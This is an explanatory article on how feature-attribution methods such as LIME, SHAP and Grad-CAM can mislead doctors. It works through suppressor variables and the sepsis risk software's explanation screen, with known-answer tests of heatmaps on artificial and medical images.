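# Misleading AI explanations and the false beliefs they cause in medicine and other high-stakes decisions

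## How AI explanations are used in diagnosis

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods attach an explanation to the output of an AI system. In medicine, the explanation usually marks the parts of a scan or a patient's record that mattered most for the system's answer. A doctor may see it as a short list beside a risk score or a patch of colour over an X-ray. The same methods apply to AI that helps judges, lenders and recruiters make decisions. An explanation can mislead even when the system's answer is right. A doctor who misreads one may reject a sound diagnosis, or form a false belief about the disease and apply it to later patients.

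### Models, features and outcomes

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, software from the Chicago company Prenosis, estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, and a doctor orders the score much like a blood test. The US medical regulator, the FDA, authorised the software in April 2024. The software uses up to 22 items from the hospital record to produce a risk score and assign the patient to one of four risk categories (FDA, 2024).

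Such software is built around a prediction model, a rule learned from past cases that turns inputs, called features, into a prediction. The ImmunoScore's features include the patient's age, temperature, breathing rate and blood pressure, and laboratory values such as procalcitonin, a substance that rises in the blood during bacterial infection. The model predicts an outcome, in this case whether the patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours.

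*FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues) describes a model built from the records of 2,366 patients, about a third of whom had the outcome. The model averages the outputs of 1,000 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no splits on the features. It works fairly well. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026) reports an area under the curve of 0.82 on 6,027 other patients, which means that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it about 82% of the time. The area under the curve for procalcitonin alone was 0.70.

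In a chest X-ray, the features are pixels. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million features, and the outcome the model predicts might be whether the patient has pneumonia. A single pixel is meaningless to a radiologist and of little use to the model, which works on combinations of pixels.

### Feature attribution

A feature attribution explains a model by scoring how important each feature is, either to the model as a whole or to one prediction. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, a web page that reproduces the FDA's summary of the tool, includes an example of the screen a clinician sees. The patient's risk score is 92 out of 100, and nobody can tell why by reading the model's 1,000 trees. The screen lists features under "Parameters Increasing Risk of Sepsis", including a breathing rate of 63 a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 77, a temperature of 39.92 °C, and raised procalcitonin,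 sodium and chloride. A second list shows the features that lowered the score: platelets, creatinine, age and white blood cell count.

The screen flags the last entry, a white cell count of 11.5 billion cells per litre, in the same way as the fever. Doctors usually take a raised count as a sign of infection, but here it is listed among the factors that lower the risk. A doctor could easily take this for a mistake by the model, but it may not be one, because of how the method computes its scores.

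A feature's importance can be scored for a whole model or for one patient. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of score global and the second local. A global method gives age one fixed score, while a local method gives it a new score for every patient. A feature that matters little on average can matter a good deal for a patient whose value is extreme. Bhargava and colleagues ranked the ImmunoScore's features globally by the average size of their local scores, ignoring plus and minus signs. Procalcitonin came first, then breathing rate and systolic blood pressure. Sodium came 18th of 22 and chloride 21st, though both were listed as raising risk for the patient with the score of 92.

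### How the common methods compute the scores

One approach is to change the inputs and watch the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method of this type called LIME. Applied to an X-ray, LIME first cuts the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies of the image with random patches greyed out, runs each copy through the model and records the prediction. Then it fits a simple weighted sum $g$, with one weight per patch, to imitate the model $f$ on these copies. It looks for the weights that make this total as small as possible:

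$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy of the image, and $\pi(z)$ is a number that gives more weight to copies closer to the original. If the pneumonia score drops whenever a certain patch goes grey, that patch gets a large positive weight. A cap on the number of patches keeps the result readable. The patch weights are the explanation, and they apply only to this image and others close to it.

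SHAP, which the ImmunoScore uses, shares a prediction out among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed the arithmetic from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among players who earned them jointly. The starting point is the base value $\phi_0$, the average prediction over all patients. The features' scores $\phi_1$ to $\phi_M$ then make up the whole distance from that average to this patient's prediction:

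$$f(x)=\phi_0+\phi_1+\phi_2+\dots+\phi_M$$

If the model is a weighted sum of independent features, each feature's score is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average value. For example, an invented model might have three features and an average prediction of 30 points.

| Feature | This patient | Average | Weight per unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 28 | 20 | +2 | +16 |
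| Temperature (°C) | 39.0 | 37.5 | +10 | +15 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | 130 | 120 | −0.5 | −5 |

The prediction is 30 + 16 + 15 − 5 = 56 points.

The "average" column may explain the odd result for white cell count. SHAP compares a patient with the average of the training data, and every patient in the ImmunoScore's training data had a suspected infection. If the typical count in that group was above 11.5, a count of 11.5 lowers the prediction relative to the group, even though it is high for a healthy person. Other causes are possible because the model is not a weighted sum. The FDA cautions in its summary that the relationship between features and the estimate "may be complex".

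In models that are not weighted sums, features interact, so the order in which they are revealed affects how much credit each one gets. For example, a model might add 20 points only if a patient has both a fever and low blood pressure. If the comparison patient has neither, revealing the fever first doesn't change the score, so the low blood pressure gets all 20 points. In the other order, the fever gets them. SHAP averages over all possible orders, which gives each feature 10 points. With 22 features there are more than 10²¹ orders, so the ImmunoScore software estimates the average from 100 rounds of random sampling.

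Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing a prediction into a score for each feature meets three conditions: the scores must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must score zero, and if a change to the model makes a feature contribute more, its score must not fall. All three conditions concern the model's output, and none refers to whether the patient is ill. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof also leaves open how to work out a prediction when some features are still hidden. One can fill in a hidden temperature from any patient in the data, or only from patients who resemble this one in the features already revealed. The two methods can give different scores for the same patient and model.

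Heatmaps show feature attributions as colours over an image, and most are computed from gradients. The gradient of a pixel is the rate at which the prediction changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. The method used to train a neural network can also compute this rate for every pixel at once. The most popular variant, Grad-CAM, uses gradients at the network's last image-processing layer instead of at the pixels. Each position in that layer corresponds to a whole region of the picture, so the heatmaps look like soft blobs.

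Heatmaps are the most common type of AI explanation in research on doctors. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated AI explanations for medical images. Feature attributions appeared in 37 of them, Grad-CAM in 20, SHAP in nine and LIME in six. X-rays were the most common type of image.

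### Three uses of an explanation

Haufe and colleagues sort the benefits that researchers promise from AI explanation methods into three groups. In a clinic, these correspond to checking the model, learning about the disease and choosing what to treat.

The best-known illustration of using an explanation to check a model comes from the 2016 LIME paper. A model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME marks sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that "a doctor can make an informed decision about whether to trust the model's prediction". The doctor would compare the marked symptoms with what is known about flu, then accept or reject the prediction. This was only a drawing in the paper's introduction, and no doctor tried it. The paper's real evidence came from outside medicine. One model sorted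 internet posts into Christian and atheist with 94% accuracy, but LIME revealed good reason to distrust it, because it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion.

Haufe and colleagues apply the same reasoning to mammograms. A radiologist would probably trust a model's cancer diagnosis if the explanation highlighted tissue that the radiologist also considers cancerous, but might dismiss the model if it highlighted tissue with no known link to cancer. Both reactions make sense only if a highlight means that the tissue is related to cancer.

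The second use treats the scores as findings about the disease. A model might pick up a combination of genes that no one had connected with an illness, and the attribution would show researchers where to look. Some papers already treat their scores this way. *Systemic immune dysregulation and local barrier failure as predictors of septic shock*, a study of appendicitis, reports from its SHAP scores that good nutritional and immune status "exhibited a substantial protective effect". *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* is stricter and says that SHAP values "should not be interpreted causally". Bhargava and colleagues describe the measurements in the ImmunoScore as "causally related to sepsis". They chose the inputs for their known role in the biology of severe illness, so the description may well be right for many of them. But their study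 only observed patients and measured how well the score predicts, which cannot establish causes.

Researchers have also searched AI explanations for treatment targets, reasoning that if a feature raises a patient's predicted risk of death, changing that feature might lower the real risk. Haufe and colleagues mention searches of this kind with intensive-care models, where the possible targets included medications. They compare this with a bank that uses software to advise a rejected loan applicant to increase their salary. A higher salary will change the software's prediction, but the attribution holds no information about whether it also makes the applicant more likely to repay.

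People outside medicine want much the same things. For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 laypeople about AI in health, driving, finance and education. The participants' reasons for wanting an explanation included judging how far to trust the AI, learning from it and improving the outcome it had predicted.

### The 2023 warning

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, tested 16 attribution methods on small artificial images with hidden block shapes. Because they had placed the shapes, they knew which pixels carried information about the outcome. The methods often marked background pixels as important even though those pixels carried no such information. Some of these errors came from suppressors, which are features that carry no information about the outcome by themselves but help a model remove noise from features that do.

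In the paper's discussion, they suggested that such errors could cause three harms: "unjustified mistrust in the model's decisions", unjustified conclusions about which features go with an outcome, for example in medical diagnosis, and reinforcement of these false beliefs as people and computers interact. The experiments involved images and models but no human readers, so these harms were conjecture. The list also omits the opposite of the first harm, in which someone accepts a wrong answer because its explanation looks right.

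Put in order, and with that omission filled, the conjecture is a chain of five links.

1. **Wrong attribution.** A model, possibly a very accurate one, comes with an explanation that gives a high score to a feature with no relation to the outcome.
2. **Misreading.** A clinician takes the score as information about the disease, when it describes only the model's calculation.
3. **Misjudged answer.** The clinician rejects a correct answer because the explanation looks wrong (unjustified mistrust), or accepts an incorrect one because the explanation looks right (misplaced trust).
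4. **False conclusion.** The clinician comes to believe that the feature goes with the disease, or causes it.
5. **Interaction loop.** People act on the belief, and the results of their actions become evidence for them or training data for the next model, so that the belief appears to gain support.

Links 3 and 4 can be alternatives as well as successive steps, because a doctor who rejects the model's answer has no reason to learn anything from it. Doctors can also misplace their trust without link 1, since a wrong answer can come with an accurate account of how the model reached it. Researchers can use mathematics and artificial data to establish whether link 1 occurs, but they need experiments with people to study links 2 to 4, and observation over months or years to study link 5.

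Ud Din and colleagues describe a trial in a working emergency department where 45 physicians received an accurate model's predictions together with Grad-CAM heatmaps. The physicians did not change their diagnoses.

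## What makes a feature attribution wrong

Researchers disagree about what makes a feature attribution wrong. Suppose an explanation gives a score of −10 to the age of an 80-year-old patient. A doctor might take this to mean that the model's output would have been higher if a lower age had been entered. The doctor might also take it to mean that 80-year-olds have the disease less often than younger patients, or that old age protects against it. The first claim is about the software, the second is about a population of patients, and the third is about the causes of the disease. The first can be true even if the other two are false.

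### Three standards

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate such claims by asking what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant. If the explanation describes only the model, a feature is irrelevant when the output never depends on it:

$$f(x)=g(x_{-j})\quad\text{for every } x$$

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computes. A model $f$ ignores feature $j$ if $f(x) = g(x_{-j})$ for some function $g$ and every patient record $x$, where $x_{-j}$ is the record without that feature. A faithful explanation gives an ignored feature a score of zero. Some explanations fail even this test. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a loan decision whose explanation cites employment stability, although the model does not use it.

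An explanation that tells a doctor something about patients has to meet a different standard, the statistical association property. Haufe and colleagues define it as a condition on the attribution method. If $e_j$ is the score of feature $X_j$ and $Y$ is the outcome, the method has the property when

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance}\;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

The symbol $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". Two quantities are independent when knowing one gives no information about the other. So a feature may score as important only if its values alone carry some information about who has the disease. The implication goes only one way, so a method can have the property and still overlook features that matter. The property also doesn't specify what size or sign a score should have.

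The standard for causes is stricter. A feature is causally irrelevant if imposing one value or another on it makes no difference to the outcome:

$$P(Y\mid do(X_j=x))=P(Y\mid do(X_j=x'))\quad\text{for all } x, x'$$

The "do" marks a value that somebody has set rather than observed. Haufe and colleagues mention a genetic condition that affects behaviour. The behaviour is evidence of the condition, so it meets the association standard, but treating the behaviour will not change anyone's genes.

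### Age and blood pressure

A score can be faithful and still fail the standards for association and cause. Haufe and colleagues illustrate this with blood pressure. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure above a baseline, the baseline rises with age, and people of all ages are equally likely to have the disease. Two patients both have a systolic reading of 150. One is 40 years old with a baseline of 120, so the reading is 30 above baseline. The other is 80 with a baseline of 140, so the reading is only 10 above. The 40-year-old is more likely to be ill, but the model needs each patient's age to subtract the baseline, even though age alone doesn't predict the disease.

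To put numbers on the scores, let the baseline be 100 plus half the patient's age, and let the model's output be the number of points by which the reading exceeds it. Let the average patient be 60 years old with a pressure of 140, which gives an average output of 10. SHAP then explains the two patients like this:

| | 40-year-old | 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 10 | 10 |
| Score for blood pressure | +10 | +10 |
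| Score for age | +10 | −10 |
| Model's output | 30 | 10 |

The arithmetic and the model are both correct, and in this example age has nothing to do with who gets the disease. But a screen like the ImmunoScore's would list the 80-year-old's age among the factors that lower the risk, with a score as large as the one for blood pressure, so age would look protective.

Age is a suppressor here because it helps the model only by removing noise from the blood pressure. Statisticians have written about suppressors since at least 1941. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, build a similar case from a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes, despite being told not to. In their simulated data, the glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate in the breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. About 15% of the patients have diabetes.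 By their formula, a patient with a reading of 130 has a probability of diabetes above 99% after eating 20 grams of carbohydrate, and below 0.1% after eating 100 grams. A large breakfast therefore gets a negative score, as if it protected people from diabetes.

Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated in the whole population but strongly related among patients with the same glucose reading, because a big breakfast accounts for a high reading and makes diabetes a less likely explanation. Statisticians call this collider bias, since the two causes collide in the measurement they both affect. Martin and Haufe note that it arises most naturally when a model works backwards from effects to their cause. Diagnosis usually works this way, so medicine is a likely place to find suppressors. It is less clear how common they are in clinical data. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors occur widely,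 but give examples rather than a count.

### The two-feature case

Haufe and colleagues reduce the problem to two features in what they call Example A. The outcome $Y$ is +1 for ill and −1 for healthy, each half the time, and the features are

$$X_1=Y+H_1,\qquad X_2=H_2$$

The noise terms $H_1$ and $H_2$ are normally distributed with mean zero, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and correlation $c$. $X_2$ is only noise, so it is independent of the outcome. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) suggest a clinical counterpart, in which a model detects epilepsy from activity in one brain region and also uses a noise probe from a region the illness doesn't affect.

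The best weights follow from a short calculation. Since the two noise terms are correlated, $X_2$ gives an estimate of the noise in $X_1$, and for normal variables the best estimate is $(c\,s_1/s_2)\,X_2$. Subtracting it leaves

$$X_1-\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}X_2=Y+R,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(R)=s_1^2(1-c^2)$$

The leftover noise $R$ is independent of $X_2$, so $X_2$ can do nothing more to reduce it. The best possible rule is to call a patient ill when the left-hand side is above zero. The weight on $X_1$ in that expression is 1 and the weight on $X_2$ is $-c\,s_1/s_2$, which means that

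$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

With $s_1^2=0.8$, $s_2^2=0.5$ and $c=0.8$, the ratio is about −1.01. If we scale the weights so that their squares add up to one, they are about 0.70 for $X_1$ and −0.71 for $X_2$. If we read the sizes of these weights as importance scores, the uninformative feature $X_2$ ranks slightly above $X_1$. $X_2$ also makes the model more accurate. The rule makes a mistake when noise moves a patient's score across zero, and dropping $X_2$ raises the standard deviation of that noise from 0.54 to 0.89 and the error rate from about 3% to about 13%.

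*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives settings at which the suppressor's weight is more than twice the informative feature's. Such comparisons are of limited value because weights depend on units. Recording $X_2$ in units twice as large would halve its values and double its weight. SHAP avoids this by multiplying the weight by the patient's distance from the average for that feature. With the numbers above, the typical size of a SHAP score is 0.94 for $X_1$ and 0.50 for $X_2$, and in this two-feature problem the suppressor's typical score is always smaller.

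For an individual patient, however, the suppressor's score can still outweigh the other feature's. A patient with $X_1=1$ and $X_2=1.5$ gets a SHAP score of +0.70 for $X_1$ and −1.07 for $X_2$. The total is below zero, so the model predicts that the patient is healthy, which is correct for 97% of such patients. Anyone seeing the two scores would conclude that $X_2$ was strong evidence of health.

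Whether $X_2$ is "relevant" depends on the question. Raskutti and colleagues define five kinds of relevance, and in Example A the two features compare as follows:

| Question | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model's output depend on the feature? | Yes | Yes |
| Does leaving it out raise the lowest possible error rate? | Yes, from 3% to 50% | Yes, from 3% to 13% |
| Does it add information once the other feature is known? | Yes | Yes |
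| Does it carry information about the outcome by itself? | Yes | No |
| Would changing it change the outcome? | No | No |

Raskutti and colleagues argue that each of these notions of importance answers a different scientific question, and that researchers should compare two methods as rivals only if both are known to address the same question.

### Which methods score suppressors

Wilming and colleagues worked out on paper what the common methods give for Example A. The gradient of a weighted sum is just its weights, so $X_2$ gets −0.71. LIME's imitation, itself a weighted sum, recovers roughly the same weights up to a common factor. SHAP gives $X_2$ its weight times its value. Three other popular methods also give it a role:

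- Partial dependence plots, which show how the average output varies with one feature, slope downwards for $X_2$.
- Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the inputs that would flip the answer, involve a change to $X_2$.
- Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature among the patients and measures the loss of accuracy, gives it a positive score.

Haufe and colleagues also list integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation as methods with this behaviour. Integrated gradients add up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through a neural network one layer at a time. A few methods gave $X_2$ a score of exactly zero, and all of these use the correlations in the training data.

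The version of SHAP that fills in hidden features only from similar patients does use the correlations, but it still gives the suppressor a nonzero score. For the patient with $X_1=1$ and $X_2=1.5$, the formula that Wilming and colleagues derived for this version gives +0.14 to $X_1$ and −0.50 to $X_2$. The suppressor's score is now more than three times the size of the informative feature's. $X_2$ correctly gets no credit when it is revealed first, but it lowers the expected output by about one point when it is revealed after $X_1$. SHAP averages over the two orders, so $X_2$ gets half of that.

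The problem also occurs beyond weighted sums. Gjølbye and colleagues constructed an outcome that depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. Two of the features contained the signals mixed with noise, and a third contained only the noise. LIME, gradients and a general-purpose version of SHAP all gave the noise-only feature substantial scores.

The usual check on an explanation is a faithfulness test, in which the tester removes or scrambles the features with high scores and sees whether the model gets worse. In Example A, removing $X_2$ raises the error rate from 3% to 13%. Shuffling $X_2$ among the patients raises it to about 19%, because the model then subtracts one patient's noise from another patient's reading. A method that marks $X_2$ as important rightly passes, since the test measures only whether the model relies on the feature.

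Wilming and colleagues also treated these tests, removal and shuffling, as attribution methods. Both rank $X_1$ first, but with the numbers used here they still give $X_2$ about a quarter of $X_1$'s score. SHAP also works by hiding features and measuring how the output changes, so a test that does much the same thing is unlikely to expose its errors.

### "True to the model"

These calculations are undisputed, but people disagree about whether the scores are mistakes. On one view the explanation is correct, because the model uses $X_2$ and would make about four times as many errors without it. Giving $X_2$ a score of zero would hide one of the two numbers that determine the output. On this view, a doctor who takes the explanation for a fact about the disease has misread it.

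Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make a careful case for this view in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The numbers mechanically cause the output, regardless of what causes what in the person's body. The output, they write, is "not a property of the external world". An attribution then only has to describe how the output responds when somebody changes the numbers.

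A method that follows the data instead of the model can also go wrong. For example, a model might copy $X_1$ and ignore $X_2$ in a population where both features are 0 for half the people and 1 for the other half. For a person with two 1s, the output is 0.5 above average. The version of SHAP that fills in hidden features from similar people gives 0.25 of this to each feature, so $X_2$ gets half the credit even though the model ignores it. The version that fills them in from everybody gives $X_2$ zero. The 0.25 score for $X_2$ fails the standard of faithfulness but meets the standard of association, the reverse of what happens with a suppressor.

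Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue from two experiments that which version of SHAP to use depends on the application. In the first, they trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP score and set the top ones to their average values one at a time. The model's predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from the version of SHAP that Janzing and colleagues prefer. In the second, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The other version, which follows the data, found more of the 40 genes, at least when the model picked only a few genes from each correlated group.

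These experiments do not solve the problem of suppressors. The loan test measured success by the model's prediction of default, so it can't show whether any of the changes would have made an applicant more likely to repay. In the gene test the features caused the outcome, but suppressors arise most naturally when the outcome causes the features. Being "true to the data" in Chen and colleagues' sense is also a weaker requirement than the statistical association property, because the method they recommend for it gave $X_2$ a score of −0.50 in Example A.

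### Changing a number and changing the thing

The blood-pressure example gives a way to test both sides. The 40-year-old has a reading of 150, which is 30 above the baseline. There are several things one could change:

| Change | Model's output | Disease |
|---|---|---|
| Someone types 80 instead of 40 in the age field | Falls from 30 to 10 | No change |
| The patient grows old, and the disease still adds 30 | Stays at 30 | No change |
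| A drug lowers the patient's pressure by 20 without treating the disease | Falls from 30 to 10 | No change |

Janzing and colleagues are right that the scores predict what happens when the age field is edited. Age's score goes from +10 to −10, and the output drops by 20. But a doctor never meets a patient whose age changes while everything else stays fixed. When a person ages, the baseline rises from 120 to 140, the reading rises with it to 170, and the subtraction cancels the change. The output doesn't respond to real ageing, so it is odd to say that the prediction is "based on" age.

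*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) makes a related criticism, that attribution methods ignore how a change in one feature may cause a change in another. The paper proposes a form of SHAP that includes these indirect effects on the prediction. This helps only partly, as Martin and Haufe found that the method still gives breakfast carbohydrates a negative score for diabetes. In one of the two possible orders of the features, the method fixes the glucose reading first, after which more carbohydrate can only lower the prediction.

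The drug example is a problem for the association standard. Blood pressure carries real information about this disease, so it meets the standard and can legitimately receive a high score. Yet lowering it with the drug improves only the predicted outcome, not the disease. A method with the statistical association property would keep a doctor from reading meaning into the patient's age, but it would not show that a highlighted feature is worth treating.

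Whether an attribution is wrong therefore depends on what its user wants to know. A software developer who wants to know which features can be removed needs the faithful score, and Haufe and colleagues accept this as a legitimate use. A loan applicant who only wants to change the bank's decision also needs the faithful score. Martens and colleagues contrast the question "why did the system deny me credit" with "why am I not credit-worthy", and the applicant can use a faithful score to answer only the first. A doctor who compares a heatmap with medical knowledge is asking about the disease, so for the doctor a high score on a suppressor is wrong.

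*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) argues against blaming only the reader when an explanation is misunderstood, because its success depends on what a person understands from it as well as on the information in it. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes how even trained business researchers turn statements about a model's prediction into statements about the real outcome, usually without saying so. If they do this in published work, a warning in the manual may not be enough to stop a doctor from doing it on a busy ward. A correct score is not much help to the patient if the doctor misreads it.

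### What the association standard misses

The statistical association property has its own weaknesses. It considers features one at a time, but some features matter only in combination. In an example from Martin and Haufe, each of two features is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the outcome is their product. Neither feature alone helps predict the outcome, but together they determine it. Read literally, the property doesn't allow either feature to be marked as important. The same problem arises with the outcome that Gjølbye and colleagues built from two hidden signals, where each useful feature on its own is as unrelated to the outcome as the noise is. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use feature attributions to discover new combinations of genes.

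A second weakness is that the property allows scores with the wrong sign. In another of Martin and Haufe's simulations, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, as it does in reality. The model also receives the patient's blood glucose and average blood sugar, which both body mass and diabetes affect. SHAP-style scores for a high body mass index are then negative. These scores satisfy the property because body mass is associated with diabetes, but a reader could conclude from them that being overweight protects people from diabetes.

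Something similar can happen with real patients. Chen and colleagues trained a model on 25,535 participants in a US health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist size. High blood pressure lowered the predicted risk. They used the model to compare versions of SHAP and did not look into the reason. It may be that blood pressure rises with age, so its weight reflects only what it adds to the prediction after age is accounted for. That weight can be negative even if high blood pressure on its own is associated with a higher risk of death.

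Real suppressors are also unlikely to be perfectly unrelated to the outcome. Wilming and colleagues concede this, and say it is then unclear what the correct score would be, except that it need not be zero. In a large enough dataset, almost any feature will show some association with the outcome, and even a faint one satisfies the property. The property therefore works best as a minimum requirement for supporting claims about the disease, since a method that meets it may still mislead.

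A feature's score can mislead even someone who reads it strictly as a statement about the model, because it doesn't show why the model uses the feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although both are equally likely to have the disease. An accurate model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex gets a nonzero score. An auditor checking for bias might want to remove sex from the model, but that would make the diagnosis worse, because the model uses sex to correct for the difference in normal levels.

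A hospital's mark on a scan poses the same difficulty. The mark may be a shortcut, if that hospital supplied most of the sick patients in the training data, or a suppressor, if it indicates only that the hospital's scanner produces brighter images. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a suppressor watermark can also get a high score, and that this would not be shortcut learning. The heatmap looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how the scans were made.

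## How often explanation methods fail tests with known answers

The calculations so far use models with two or three features, simple enough to solve on paper. To test whether the same errors occur in neural networks that process images, researchers need images for which they already know the right explanation.

### Why real scans cannot settle it

Anyone can check a heatmap against a radiologist's outline of a tumour, but a heatmap that falls outside the outline may still be right. Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, point out that people often use machine learning in the hope of finding patterns that experts have missed. If a heatmap marked such a pattern, a comparison with the expert's outline would count it as an error. Experts can also mark the wrong thing, because medical knowledge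 changes. Oliveira and colleagues give the example of protein plaques in the brain, whose role in causing dementia is now in dispute.

Experts also differ in how much of an image they mark for the same finding. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, compared the outlines that two groups of radiologists drew of the same 1,294 findings under the same instructions. The median outline covered about 19% of the image in one group and 12% in the other.

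In a known-answer test, researchers make the images themselves. They decide which pixels differ between two classes, train a model to tell the classes apart, and check whether the explanations mark those pixels.

### XAI-TRIS

Clark and colleagues hid T-shaped and L-shaped figures, each made of four square blocks, in images of 64 by 64 pixels. They set four tasks:

| Task | What separates the two classes |
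|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left, or an L near the bottom right, added to the background |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes in the same places, multiplied with the background instead of added |
| Moving | A T or an L anywhere in the image, turned by any multiple of 90 degrees |
| Sign | Both shapes are always present, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign (both added or both subtracted) or opposite signs |

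Each task came with three backgrounds: random noise, random noise blurred so that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and grey versions of ordinary photographs. That made 12 datasets of 40,000 images each. The blurred noise creates suppressors, because a background pixel next to a shape resembles the noise underneath the shape.

Clark and colleagues trained three types of model: a linear model (for the linear task only), a plain four-layer neural network, and a convolutional network, which is designed for images. They adjusted the strength of the shapes until the models were right at least 80% of the time on average, and the final accuracies ranged from 86% to 100%. They applied the sixteen methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and several versions of SHAP. They scored only explanations of correct predictions, so that a wrong prediction could not account for a bad explanation.

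One of their metrics is importance mass accuracy, the share of the total score that falls on the shapes:

$$\text{IMA}=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, and $F$ is the set of pixels that belong to the shapes. If an image had five pixels, with scores of 4 and 2 for the two in the shape and 1, 3 and 2 for the three in the background, the importance mass accuracy would be 6/12, or 0.5. A perfect explanation scores 1. One that marks only part of a shape can also score 1, which is fair because a model may need only that part. In the sign task, no single pixel is enough to tell the classes apart, so Clark and colleagues also count a pixel as important if they placed it there to encode the class.

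The paper names no best method because the results varied so much. Scores were usually lower with blurred noise than with plain noise, and importance mass accuracy fell most clearly in the moving task. This drop would be expected if the methods assign importance to suppressors, but suppressors may not explain all of it, because the shapes in three of the four tasks were also fainter against the blurred noise.

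With blurred backgrounds, a Laplace filter, a simple formula that marks abrupt changes in brightness, beat nearly all the explanation methods on the moving and sign tasks, even though it doesn't use the model at all. The models were at least 99.5% accurate on these tasks, so explanations of them should have beaten the filter. As Gjølbye and colleagues note, the shapes in these tasks have sharp lines that such filters detect especially easily, and the same filters failed on example brain scans whose lesions had no clear edges, so an edge filter shouldn't replace SHAP.

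Models with almost the same accuracy also had very different explanations. On moving shapes with blurred backgrounds, the plain network was right 99.5% of the time and the convolutional network 100%, but the convolutional network's explanations were much better. The explanation methods also wrongly marked different background pixels for the two networks. A hospital choosing between two such models on accuracy alone would miss these differences.

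### Artificial lesions in brain scans

Oliveira and colleagues ran a similar test on more realistic images. They took MRI slices from about 1,000 healthy adults and added three to five artificial lesions to each slice. The lesions resembled white matter hyperintensities, bright spots linked to ageing and dementia. Half of the slices had round lesions and half had irregular ones, and a network had to tell the two kinds of slice apart, a distinction with no medical meaning. The more natural task of telling healthy brains from ill ones would not have worked as a test, because it is hard to say which pixels make a brain healthy.

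If the lesions in a slice cover 300 pixels, the score is the share of the explanation's 300 highest-rated pixels that lie inside the lesions. Nearly all the networks were more than 90% accurate, but on 2,371 slices that every network classified correctly, the explanations ranged "from very good to very poor". In Oliveira and colleagues' example, most methods marked most of the lesions but generally missed some. One older method, deconvolution, sometimes produced a regular grid over the whole brain.

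More accurate networks tended to have better explanations, but what a network had learned first also mattered. Some networks had first learned to recognise everyday objects in photographs, and others to tell male from female brains. The networks trained first on photographs were more accurate on the lesions, yet when Oliveira and colleagues compared networks of similar accuracy, those trained first on brains had better explanations. The researchers tested only one network design, so these results may not carry over to others.

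### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

For real disease, the nearest thing to a known answer is an expert's outline of it on the image. The best-known comparison of heatmaps with such outlines used CheXlocalize, a set of Stanford chest X-rays that Saporta and colleagues released in 2022. According to *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others marked the same images to measure human accuracy. The heatmaps located disease less accurately than those three did.

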